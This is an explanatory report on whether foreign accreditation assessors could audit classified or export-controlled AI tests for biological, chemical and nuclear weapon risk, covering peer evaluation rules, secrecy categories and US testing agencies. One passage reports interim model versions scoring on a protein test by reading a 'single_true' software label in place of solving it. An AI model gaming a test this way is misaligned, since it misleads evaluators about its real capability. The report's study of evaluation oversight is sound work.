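# Can foreign assessors audit classified and export-controlled AI testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks?

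## What would a foreign assessor need to see?

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI models to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Some of this testing uses classified information, which a government restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Some uses export-controlled information, which is often unclassified but cannot legally be shared with foreigners without a licence or an exemption.

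Ordinary laboratory testing depends on openness to outsiders. A laboratory that tests toys or drinking water gains acceptance abroad through accreditation, a formal attestation that it is competent to do particular tests. Accreditation is recognized across borders because people from other countries come and check how each country's system works. This openness conflicts with the secrecy of classified and export-controlled testing when one state asks another to accept the result of a weapons-related AI test. Someone then has to decide whether an outsider may watch the test or audit it in some other way, and how much to rely on the result if no outsider is allowed to.

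### A test in state A, a decision in state B

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what an AI model could do for someone who meant harm. The evaluator, the organisation that runs the test, gives the model questions or longer tasks related to that harm, marks the answers and compares the marks with a baseline such as the performance of human specialists. Some evaluations use human volunteers. One group attempts a harmless task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the difference between their results gives an estimate of how much the model helps.

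Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator may ask for a version with weaker safeguards. The evaluator's staff also work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. They then have to judge whether the model would give meaningful help to a would-be weapon maker, because no instrument can measure that.

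Suppose an evaluator in state A, the host state, spends several weeks testing a new model for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Some of its staff hold clearances from state A's government, and some of the test tasks contain information that they are not allowed to show to foreigners. The evaluator concludes that the model does not materially raise the risk in any of the three domains. The developer also wants to sell the model in state B, the relying state, where a regulator asks for evidence on the same risks. The regulator receives only a short report with the conclusion and a summary of the methods.

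State B's regulator could rerun the tests, but it would need its own specialists, its own set of sensitive tasks and the developer's cooperation. It could also refuse the report or accept it without rerunning the tests. Accreditation exists to give a regulator that accepts the report some grounds for trusting it.

### The accreditation chain

Normally, the evaluator would apply for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. State A's national accreditation body would send assessors, who would examine the laboratory's methods, records and staff and watch some of the testing. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for organisations that accredit others.

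State B's regulator has no better reason to trust state A's accreditation body than to trust state A's evaluator. Peer evaluation addresses this by having assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies check the one in state A. Every four years, for example, a multinational team of more than ten people spends at least a week on site reviewing UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. A body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Most of this happens within regional groups, which also check each other. European Accreditation, the group for Europe, undergoes peer evaluation every four years.

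For ordinary goods, the chain avoids much repeat testing. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* gives the example of a Swiss test report that South Korea or the United States can accept without repeating the tests.

Two worldwide associations used to link the regional arrangements: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), chiefly for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), chiefly for certification bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over both roles on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI*, a page by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). One Multilateral Recognition Arrangement has absorbed the two older ones, and existing results are still recognised without a break, according to *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*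 (2026), a letter to regulators signed by Global ACI's chair and published by Australia's accreditation body, NATA. Laboratories may keep using the old marks until about January 2029. Global ACI's *Newsletter* for November 2026 gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a common new mark.

European Accreditation counts 126 accreditation bodies as full members of Global ACI. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, was still not a member in April 2026, during Global ACI's first months. DAkkS (2026) reported that it had submitted a letter of intent and attended that month's meetings as an observer, and that the federal economics ministry would make the final decision.

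Joining the arrangement does not oblige anyone to accept a test result. DAkkS points out that recognition follows only where a state's law refers to the arrangement, or where the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. Global ACI's letter includes a model clause for regulators that ties acceptance to "the relevant standard and scope". State B could therefore refer to the arrangement in its AI rules for some kinds of test but exclude weapons-related tests.

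### Witnessing, files and confidentiality

The rulebook for peer evaluation is called A2. IAF/ILAC (2025) issued the latest edition on 10 September 2025, and it becomes mandatory in March 2027. The merger has not replaced A2, which APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group, still cites in its April 2026 rules. IAAC's *Policies & Procedures for an MLA Among Accreditation Bodies* (2018) notes that the group for the Americas based its procedures on an earlier edition.

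A2 defines witnessing narrowly, as observing an accreditation body while it assesses a laboratory or similar organisation. In the running case, state A's assessor watches the evaluator's staff, and the foreign peer watches the assessor. Before the merger, ILAC described the same sequence, in which peers first spend time at the accreditation body's office and then attend real assessments. The foreign peer is there to judge the assessor's competence but, being in the same room, hears and reads much of the same information.

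Peers should generally witness an assessment under each accreditation standard, including ISO/IEC 17025, at every regular evaluation. A regional group may relax this rule after a risk analysis, provided that peers witness at least half of the activities each time and all of them within two consecutive evaluations. On a four-year cycle, up to eight years could therefore pass between foreign visits to a testing laboratory.

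Peer evaluators sample assessments for each standard, not for each laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 covers all kinds of testing laboratories, so a peer evaluator could witness an assessment at a food laboratory and never visit the AI evaluator. State A's accreditation body also lists the assessments the peers can choose from, though it must follow criteria that the team leader sets. In principle, a host state could keep every foreigner out of its weapons-related AI testing and still hold a valid signature to the arrangement.

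Such a signature should give State B little reassurance, because it would rest on evidence about quite different work. The peers can press for more evidence under the rules. The team leader or the regional group's management committee can name further activities for the team to witness, and a regional group can set extra requirements for a new sub-field. Each witnessed assessment must cover some of the laboratory's sub-fields as well as the whole standard.

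It is harder to keep the peers from seeing files than from entering rooms. Whatever the risk analysis finds, they must review a representative sample of files for every standard, and for every sub-field under the arrangement that they have not already covered by witnessing. If AI testing for weapons risk became a separate sub-field, the sample would include its files. The peers read assessment reports, the records behind accreditation decisions, the accreditation body's detailed self-assessment, and evidence of how the body chose its assessors and matched their expertise to the laboratory's work. They must receive all the documents at least three months before the visit, accurately translated if the evaluation is in another language. For work that involves secrets, this may be a heavier demand than the visit itself, because the peers keep the documents for months but stay on site for only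 a week.

Remote work could partly replace the visit. On-site work is the norm, and A2 requires it for a first evaluation and for any extension to a new main scope. When the pandemic closed borders, IAF/ILAC (2021) accepted fully remote peer evaluations as unavoidable in the short term. The 2025 rules allow similar departures in "extraordinary situations", which include war and geopolitical tension, and mention reducing or omitting witnessing and reviewing more files instead. This precedent is of limited help to state A, because secrecy law would block documents as well as people, while closed borders blocked only people. A2 also defines an extraordinary situation as unforeseeable, which is hard to say of a standing secrecy law.

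The confidentiality rules are strict by commercial standards. Everyone who sees non-public information about the accreditation body must first sign a declaration of confidentiality. The body and the team agree in advance what will happen to the information afterwards. Reports are not made public. The management committee may release one to a named interested party only at the accreditation body's request, and only after references to individuals have been removed.

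Within the system, though, members and observers of the management committee should have access to the report, an independent group reviews it, and the body that takes the final decision works from the full text. Those readers come from many countries, and so do the peers. A2 recommends drawing the team from as many accreditation bodies as possible, with preferably no more than two people from any one economy. State A's body can object to a proposed team, but it does not pick the members. A2 contains no provision for security clearances or classified material. The closest requirement is that the accreditation body tell the team about hazards and "local requirements/conditions".

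The standard approach assigns one team member to each scope, so as few as one foreigner might enter a testing laboratory. This favours the host, because a state that would never admit a delegation might admit one person it had vetted. It would then have to decide what that person could write down for everyone else.

### Three kinds of visitor

People who ask whether a foreigner could audit such a test often mean different kinds of visitor. The peer evaluator described above comes to assess state A's accreditation body and sees the AI evaluator only incidentally.

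A foreign accreditation body might instead accredit the evaluator directly. State B's own assessors would travel to state A, read the evaluator's records and watch its staff run tests, so they would need the fullest access of all. Accreditation bodies may do this but prefer to avoid it. A2 requires each body to have a policy on accreditation across frontiers, and the Swiss Accreditation Service says that, where possible, another national accreditation body carries out any assessment that has to take place in another country. Direct accreditation might still be the only route if state A had no accreditation body able to judge AI testing.

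The visitor could also be a regulator from state B who comes to inspect. An accreditation assessor checks whether the evaluator is competent in general, while a regulator wants to know whether a particular model or report meets state B's law, and may want to see the tasks and transcripts behind the conclusion. The recognition arrangement does not give a regulator a right of entry, which would have to come from state A's consent or a treaty. State A's secrecy and export laws could obstruct all three visitors.

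A regulator may be willing to let the host government observe on its behalf. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists American accreditation bodies whose work foreign governments accept under trade agreements. To stay on the list, a body must belong to a peer-evaluated arrangement and invite NIST to take part in its evaluations. It must also undergo witness audits at its laboratories, normally every two years for a newly listed body, and send NIST the paperwork within 30 days. The foreign government sets the technical requirements, and an American agency checks that the accreditation body meets them. In the running case, state A could similarly send a cleared official to observe. However, the NIST model uses the official to supplement foreign peer evaluation, not to replace it.

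### What there is to examine

To tell whether the evaluator in state A does sound work, an assessor of any nationality would have to look at eight things.

| Part of the test | What the assessor needs to find out | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Do they measure help with the harm that the report names? | A sample of tasks, read with a specialist in the field |
| Answer keys | Are the answers right, and could the model have met them in training? | A specialist's check of the keys, and a record of everyone who has held a copy |
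| Grading | Would another grader give the same marks? | The marking rules, and a second marking of the same answers |
| Model access | Which version did the staff test, and with which safeguards switched on? | Access logs and the agreement with the developer |
| Elicitation effort | How hard did the staff try to get the model to succeed? | Records of prompts, tools, attempts and hours, and some time spent watching |
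| Transcripts | Do the scores match what the model wrote? | Complete transcripts, including those of failed runs |
| Staff competence | Do the people who write and mark the tasks know the subject? | Qualifications, training records and interviews |
| Final judgement | Does the conclusion follow from the scores? | The written reasoning, any threshold fixed beforehand, and any dissent |

Elicitation deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because the staff in state A reported that the model does not materially raise the risk. A low score supports that finding if they tried hard and the model still failed, but supports it very little if they gave up early, used a clumsy prompt or left a safeguard on by mistake. The score can be the same either way. An assessor can tell which happened only from the record of effort, and learns more from that record after seeing the staff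 at work.

Two competent teams could agree on every score and still disagree about the final judgement of whether the results amount to meaningful help, since that depends on what a would-be weapon maker already knows and where that person is likely to get stuck. In a sensitive domain, state A may protect the facts that would settle the disagreement. An assessor who sees the scores without those facts can check the arithmetic and the paperwork, but has to take the final judgement on trust.

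State A's assessor goes through all eight items, and the peer evaluator only has to judge how well the assessor did it. This reduces the demand on state A, though by how much is debatable. A peer who is not allowed to read the tasks can still see whether the assessor asked to read them, brought a specialist and followed up on a weak answer, but cannot tell whether the assessor read a bad task and failed to notice. In an assessment of a water laboratory, the peer would usually know enough chemistry to catch that mistake.

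The four-year gap between peer evaluations is a further problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Accreditation attests to an organisation's competence, which lasts longer than any one finding. But an evaluator's methods also have to keep up with the models, and a visit three years ago is weak evidence of how good the current methods are.

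### Proposals to accredit AI evaluators

All of this assumes that someone accredits evaluators of frontier AI, the most capable current models. In the proposals published in 2026, a system for doing so has yet to be built. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, a Federation of American Scientists memo of 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is good evidence, though not proof, that no significant accreditation scheme was operating at the time.

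Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse in the United States that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them directly. Fees from companies that opt in would pay for the audits. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to companies, so that a developer could no longer choose a friendly auditor. Their main worry, commercial influence, is fair, but addressing it would do little to help state B's regulator. The clearinghouse would do the job of state A's accreditation body, and foreign governments would still need a reason to trust it. In the existing system, peer evaluation provides that reason.

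Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as an independent outsider's thorough check of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply. The auditor would need "deep, secure access" to information that the company does not publish. Auditors would do much of what an evaluator does here, but would look at the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

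They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the lowest, matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend AAL-2, with more access and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they judge neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. If a private auditor with a contract and the company's cooperation cannot yet rule out such deception, a foreign assessor from state B with restricted access is unlikely to do better.

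Brundage and colleagues list "credible oversight of auditors" first among the conditions for their plan, and accreditation is one form it could take. They also want incentives for auditing to reach frontier developers internationally. For confidential material, they suggest showing certain items only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, or using an AI system to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. Companies already give financial auditors and penetration testers controlled access to sensitive information, which Brundage and colleagues take as a sign that AI companies could do the same. The comparison holds for trade secrets, because a company can choose to share what it owns, but the evaluator in state A cannot make that choice about information that its government has classified.

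## What is secret in a biological, chemical or nuclear test of an AI model?

The evaluator in state A might keep part of a test from an assessor for four reasons: classification, export control, the danger of spreading harmful knowledge, and the need to keep test questions unseen or protect someone's property. Each reason excludes different people, so an arrangement that resolves one for an assessor may not resolve the others.

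### Four reasons to withhold information

Classified material is closed to most of state A's own citizens as well as to foreigners. State A could give a foreigner access by agreeing with state B to honour state B's clearances, or by declassifying the material.

Export control depends on nationality. A student may read their own country's controlled technical data, while a cleared officer from an allied country needs a licence to see it. The control can also apply to the model under test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter from the United States government that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. While the letter applied in full, a foreign evaluator would have needed a licence to receive either model, even to ask it harmless questions. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, with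 tighter safeguards.

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do harm, whether or not a law protects it. The risk depends on how many people hold the information and how careful they are, so a clearance or a licence does not remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an openly published paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, prints the instructions given to an AI model that sorts documents, but replaces the list of sensitive topics with "REDACTED". An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting an assessor read the material on site without taking a copy.

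The fourth reason for secrecy is partly to keep the test reliable. In February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web for its user, it explained that such a model could look up the answers to a published test and score well without being able to solve the problems. Evaluators therefore had to keep the answers off the public internet, as well as keeping the test out of the training data. An assessor can read the questions without damaging the test unless a copy leaks. If one does, the evaluator can write new questions. Some tests also use data owned by a company or a university group, which can agree to show it to the assessor.

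The same questions can be secret for more than one reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes 60 questions that the company wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific on the practical side of making a biological threat. OpenAI presents their unpublished status as a safeguard against contamination. Their subject would be reason enough to withhold them, so a promise not to leak them to model developers would address only the concern about contamination.

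### Nuclear: answers that only a government can mark

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls it the most extreme form of classified information because it is "born secret," meaning that it is protected from the moment it exists, before any official has reviewed it. A company without access to Restricted Data can write questions about nuclear weapons, but it cannot check some of the answers.

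OpenAI faced this limit when it tested deep research with two sets of questions. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on topics relevant to preventing proliferation. The other covered expert knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive. An academic could write such questions. For o1, an earlier model, OpenAI credited both sets to a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

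OpenAI concluded that its deep research tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It said it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its assessment of certain steps. It also said a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. Anthropic has since worked on nuclear risk with the department's national laboratories and nuclear security agency.

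However, part of the reasoning behind a nuclear verdict is public. OpenAI also pointed out that fissile material and the plants that produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. State B's regulator can weigh that argument without seeing any test questions, but it cannot judge from public facts how much a model would help someone who already had the material.

A more recent private study, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, left weapon design out of its nuclear scenario. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned attacks, some with a model's help and some with only ordinary internet access. In the chemical and biological scenarios, they had to plan production and turning the product into a weapon. The nuclear scenario, which Gupta and colleagues say was inspired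 by real cases, went from acquiring resources to transporting them and crossing a border. Whatever the reason for leaving design out, the study did not need anyone to mark answers about it, and its nuclear result is little evidence of how much a model would help with design.

Under the "born secret" rule, a model might also produce classified information itself. If information is protected from the moment it exists, a model that worked out an accurate detail of weapon design from open sources could arguably have created Restricted Data, even though nobody had given it any. This is an inference from the rule, and whether the rule covers machine output is debatable. But a careful host government would probably treat transcripts of tests on weapon design as classified until someone with a clearance had read them.

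The marks could be sensitive too. If a cleared specialist marks an answer as correct, anyone who has both the answer and the mark has expert confirmation that the answer is right. State A could more safely release one overall score, but an assessor would learn much less from it about the quality of the test.

### Chemical: open chemistry and few separate tests

Much of the chemistry that evaluators ask about is in the open literature, and at least one set of questions is public. That set, the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), has 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry and on chemicals with both civilian and harmful uses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta used it to test a code-writing model before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The model answered 64.6 percent correctly, and three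 other open models scored between 65.9 and 76.5 percent. Since both the questions and the model are public, a laboratory in state B could repeat this test without asking anyone in state A.

The law limits what evaluators may do as well as what they may show. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that a study of AI help with weapons could inadvertently break national security law or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same risk exists under the Biological Weapons Convention, and both doing the study and publishing its results could be violations. The report adds that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it hard to check whether toxins designed with AI would work.

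Armed forces that prepare for chemical attack probably hold unpublished information on detection and protection, and some of it would help an evaluator judge a model's answer. There is little public evidence of how often AI tests use it.

There may be no chemical test for a foreign assessor to watch. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a single rating for biological and chemical capability, but every automated test it lists for that rating is biological. OpenAI says it uses biological tests as indicators for both because biological threats are potentially more severe. Meta's private tests in this area are also all biological. If state B's regulator receives a verdict labelled "biological and chemical", it should ask whether anyone tested chemical capability. Chemical scenarios can be tested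 separately, as Gupta and colleagues did.

### Biological: unclassified and still hazardous

Companies and private evaluators can do much of the biological testing because the relevant skills exist in ordinary laboratories. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, accepts that some tests for weapons risk need classified data but warns that the need for clearances "should not be overestimated". It argues that much of the work on biological tests requires no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model explains a method or works out why an experiment failed.

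One of Anthropic's 2025 tests shows how much of this work private organisations can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the professional services firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined.

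Nothing in that description requires a clearance, but publishing the plans would be irresponsible. A host state might have no legal power to stop the developer from showing them to a foreign assessor, but the developer might still refuse.

For some tests, even the correct answers are public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) points to ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations change proteins. Researchers built it to measure how well specialised biology models perform, and the centre proposed using it to measure their risks too. The developers of one such model, ESM3, had already compared a version trained without certain viral data with one trained on all the data. The centre also said that very few risk tests for these models were public at the time, and asked for secure computing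 infrastructure to be built alongside new tests because of the information hazard.

Classified information is more likely to enter a test through the threat model, which is the evaluator's account of who might attack, what skills they would have, and where they would get stuck. Thurnherr and colleagues say a test developer might use classified data on existing engineered pathogens. Bengio and colleagues say relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how state actors use AI. An evaluator without this information can still measure what a model knows, but may misjudge which parts of that knowledge an attacker lacks.

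### Public tests, private tests and proxies

Meta sorts its tests into three groups. The first is public and includes WMDP and two sets of laboratory questions, LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench. The second is private and includes two tests from SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, which cover skills that have legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. The third is private and high-risk, and Meta reserves it for tests about harmful biological agents or deliberate substitutes for them.

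OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra also differ in how much an outsider could see. Four of them measure whether a model could help a novice create a known threat:

- SecureBio supplied 322 virology questions and has published a paper with the scores of 36 experts.
- OpenAI adapted 108 questions from a public set, ProtocolQA, and had 19 scientists answer them for comparison.
- The 60 questions written with Gryphon Scientific are unpublished.
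- For the remaining test, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, with three questions on each, and OpenAI chose procedures that are not available online.

OpenAI publishes the size of each test, the pass mark and the model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored above the pass mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as able to give novices meaningful help.

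Evaluators often use a proxy task, a harmless or less sensitive task that stands in for a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of making a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria, and say evaluators use proxies because of the legal limits and information hazards. Meta built one of its proxy tests with the firm Frontier Design Group and outside experts. They chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones, wrote 60 detailed protocols for working with them, and turned the protocols into 400 multiple-choice questions.

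Using a proxy in place of a dangerous organism makes an experiment safer and easier to do legally, but the test questions may still be unfit to share. Meta keeps its own proxies in the private high-risk group. The choice of proxy can itself reveal which properties of the dangerous organism matter.

Other proxies are secret mainly because their data is unpublished, which may change. OpenAI's newest tests measure whether a model could help an expert create a novel threat. Three of them use unpublished experimental results from outside collaborators, on a well-studied human protein, on how certain coronaviruses enter cells, and on viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI describes the virus experiments as less directly relevant to a threat than the problem they stand in for, or not directly relevant at all. If the collaborators publish their data, there will be little reason left to keep it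 from a foreign assessor, but it will also lose most of its value as a test.

It is uncertain how well proxies measure the real danger. OpenAI reasons that its protein test is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited ability at the harder task. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the elicitation was thorough. OpenAI also acknowledges that setting a pass mark is difficult for each of the three new tests. It relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a calculated baseline.

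Small choices in scoring can change the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent on the Gryphon Scientific questions, below the pass mark of 80 percent. It had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI discloses both figures, but an assessor would need the transcripts to check which answers were refusals.

Transcripts also exposed a fault in one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions inferred this from a software label containing the phrase "single_true". An assessor who saw only the scores could not have detected this fault.

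Bengio and colleagues write that full studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare, expensive and legally constrained. They add that most evaluations look at one AI tool at a time, although a real project might combine several, and that developers report results in varying detail or withhold them because they are sensitive. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

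### Which parts are open, restricted or classified

The table below gives the usual status of each part of a test. "Restricted" means withheld for a reason other than classification. Evidence is "firm" if several developers' documents show the status directly, "fair" if the status rests on one or two sources, and "weak" if it is mainly inferred.

| Part of the test | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
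|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Some open, many restricted (firm) | Some open, others restricted (fair) | Mostly restricted; classified if they draw on weapon-design secrets (fair) |
| Answer key | Mostly restricted; some published laboratory data (firm) | Open for public question sets, otherwise restricted (fair) | Restricted for general knowledge, classified for design secrets (fair) |
| Grading | Method open, detailed marking rules often restricted (fair) | Method open, detailed marking rules often restricted (weak) | Method open in private studies; marks on design answers probably classified (weak) |
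| Transcripts | Restricted (fair) | Restricted (weak) | Restricted, possibly classified (weak) |
| Threat model | Outline open, intelligence on state programmes classified (fair) | Outline open, some defence knowledge probably classified (weak) | Outline open for theft and smuggling, much of the rest probably classified (weak) |
| Threshold | Open (firm) | Open, usually shared with biology (firm) | Open in some private studies (fair) |
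| Verdict | Open (firm) | Open, usually shared with biology (firm) | Open where a company publishes one (fair) |

The bottom rows of the table are the most open because developers want the public to know the outcome. For example, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but judges that it has not reached the level for novel ones (CB-2). State B's regulator can read these conclusions, but most of the evidence it would need to check them is in the higher, more secret rows.

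### Are these domains too sensitive to share?

A host government could argue that all three domains are too dangerous for any outsider to examine. OpenAI's statement that it could not fully assess nuclear risk without government help gives this view some support. A government might also fear that a foreign assessor could learn something sensitive by combining pieces of a test that are harmless individually.

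Published tests are evidence against treating the three domains alike. Private organisations, apparently without using classified material, have written biological tests, recruited volunteers, graded the volunteers' work and published their conclusions. Gupta and colleagues did this in all the domains, including nuclear, and published their criteria and scoring measures. Radiological weapons were the only type for which they confirmed a material increase in what non-experts could plan.

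This evidence is biased, though, because outsiders can read only the studies that avoid classified information. Those studies cannot show how much classified testing happens or how important it is. They support a strong conclusion about biology, where a test can be good without using secret information, but a much weaker one about nuclear weapons, where they leave out the hardest questions.

Some unclassified material may still be unfit for general release, but a host has more ways to share it than it has for classified material. A virologist from state B could read biological test questions under a confidentiality agreement, with the owner's consent and an export licence if the law required one. A private agreement of this kind could not authorise access to Restricted Data.

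Some information is missing from public reports for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including how they ran them and how the results influenced their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares some of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with that standard. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report has met the STREAM criteria. Developers could publish much of the missing information about method without revealing any dangerous test questions.

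## Who runs these tests today, and how much of the work is classified?

Most published results on weapons-related AI tests come from developers. Governments test the same models, using specialists and information that companies lack, but publish much less. The evaluator in state A could be a government office, a company or a private auditor working inside a company, and a foreign assessor would face different obstacles at each.

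### The American centre and its partners

The main government evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most accounts of its work call it CAISI.

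In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support "testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will undergo testing in such environments, but NIST's wording shows only that the agreements allow it.

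The agreements have to provide for this because a tester cannot type a classified question into a company's ordinary service, where the question and answer would be stored on computers not approved to hold them. The model has to run on a system cleared for the material, and the transcripts have to stay there. Even the developer's staff could not read the model's answers without security clearances.

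By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This is good evidence that CAISI has experience and unusual access. However, NIST did not break the count down by subject or classification, so state B's regulator cannot tell how many of the evaluations were biological or what share of the work was classified.

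CAISI also borrows expertise from other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
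- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

More than ten agencies had taken part in the taskforce by May 2026. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

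This division of labour would complicate accreditation, which covers a single organisation. One agency may arrange access to the model while another writes the questions and marks the answers. An assessor who found CAISI's records in order would still not know how well a specialist at an Energy Department laboratory had marked the answers.

The Energy Department matters most for nuclear risk. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and its weapons laboratories employ people cleared to work with Restricted Data. In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden directed the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to develop rapid tests of whether AI models could add to nuclear and radiological risks. He also called for infrastructure that could run classified and unclassified tests and use Restricted Data. The memorandum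 is the clearest official sign that a full nuclear evaluation has a classified part, but it only ordered the department to build this capability and does not show how often anyone uses it.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gives the Energy Secretary the separate task of working with defence and intelligence officials to help industry make data centres and advanced AI more secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include joint testing.

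### A classified process for cyber capabilities

The government has disclosed more about how it organises classified tests of AI cyber capabilities. The rules are in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is unclear from the order whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it.

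The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days may end well before the public release. Under the order, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

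All of this concerns cyber capabilities. The order does not mention the Energy Department or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it sets no rule for those three domains. It is useful here as an example of how a government arranges secret testing with private companies.

This example is not encouraging for state B, because the tasks are classified and the threshold may be too. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for sharing them with foreign governments. In biology, developers publish their thresholds and verdicts, but state B could lose even that information if state A moved its biological testing into a process like this one.

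The order also protects developers by making the government's access to their models subject to safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk. An assessor would therefore need the developer's agreement to see the model as well as the government's permission to watch the test.

The Congressional Research Service identifies several weaknesses in the order that an assessor would also want to examine. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

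The agencies may also lack the people to run even a well-designed process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Peer evaluators are supposed to notice such a shortage in an accreditation body, but no outside body has that role in the classified process.

### Less public evidence since June 2026

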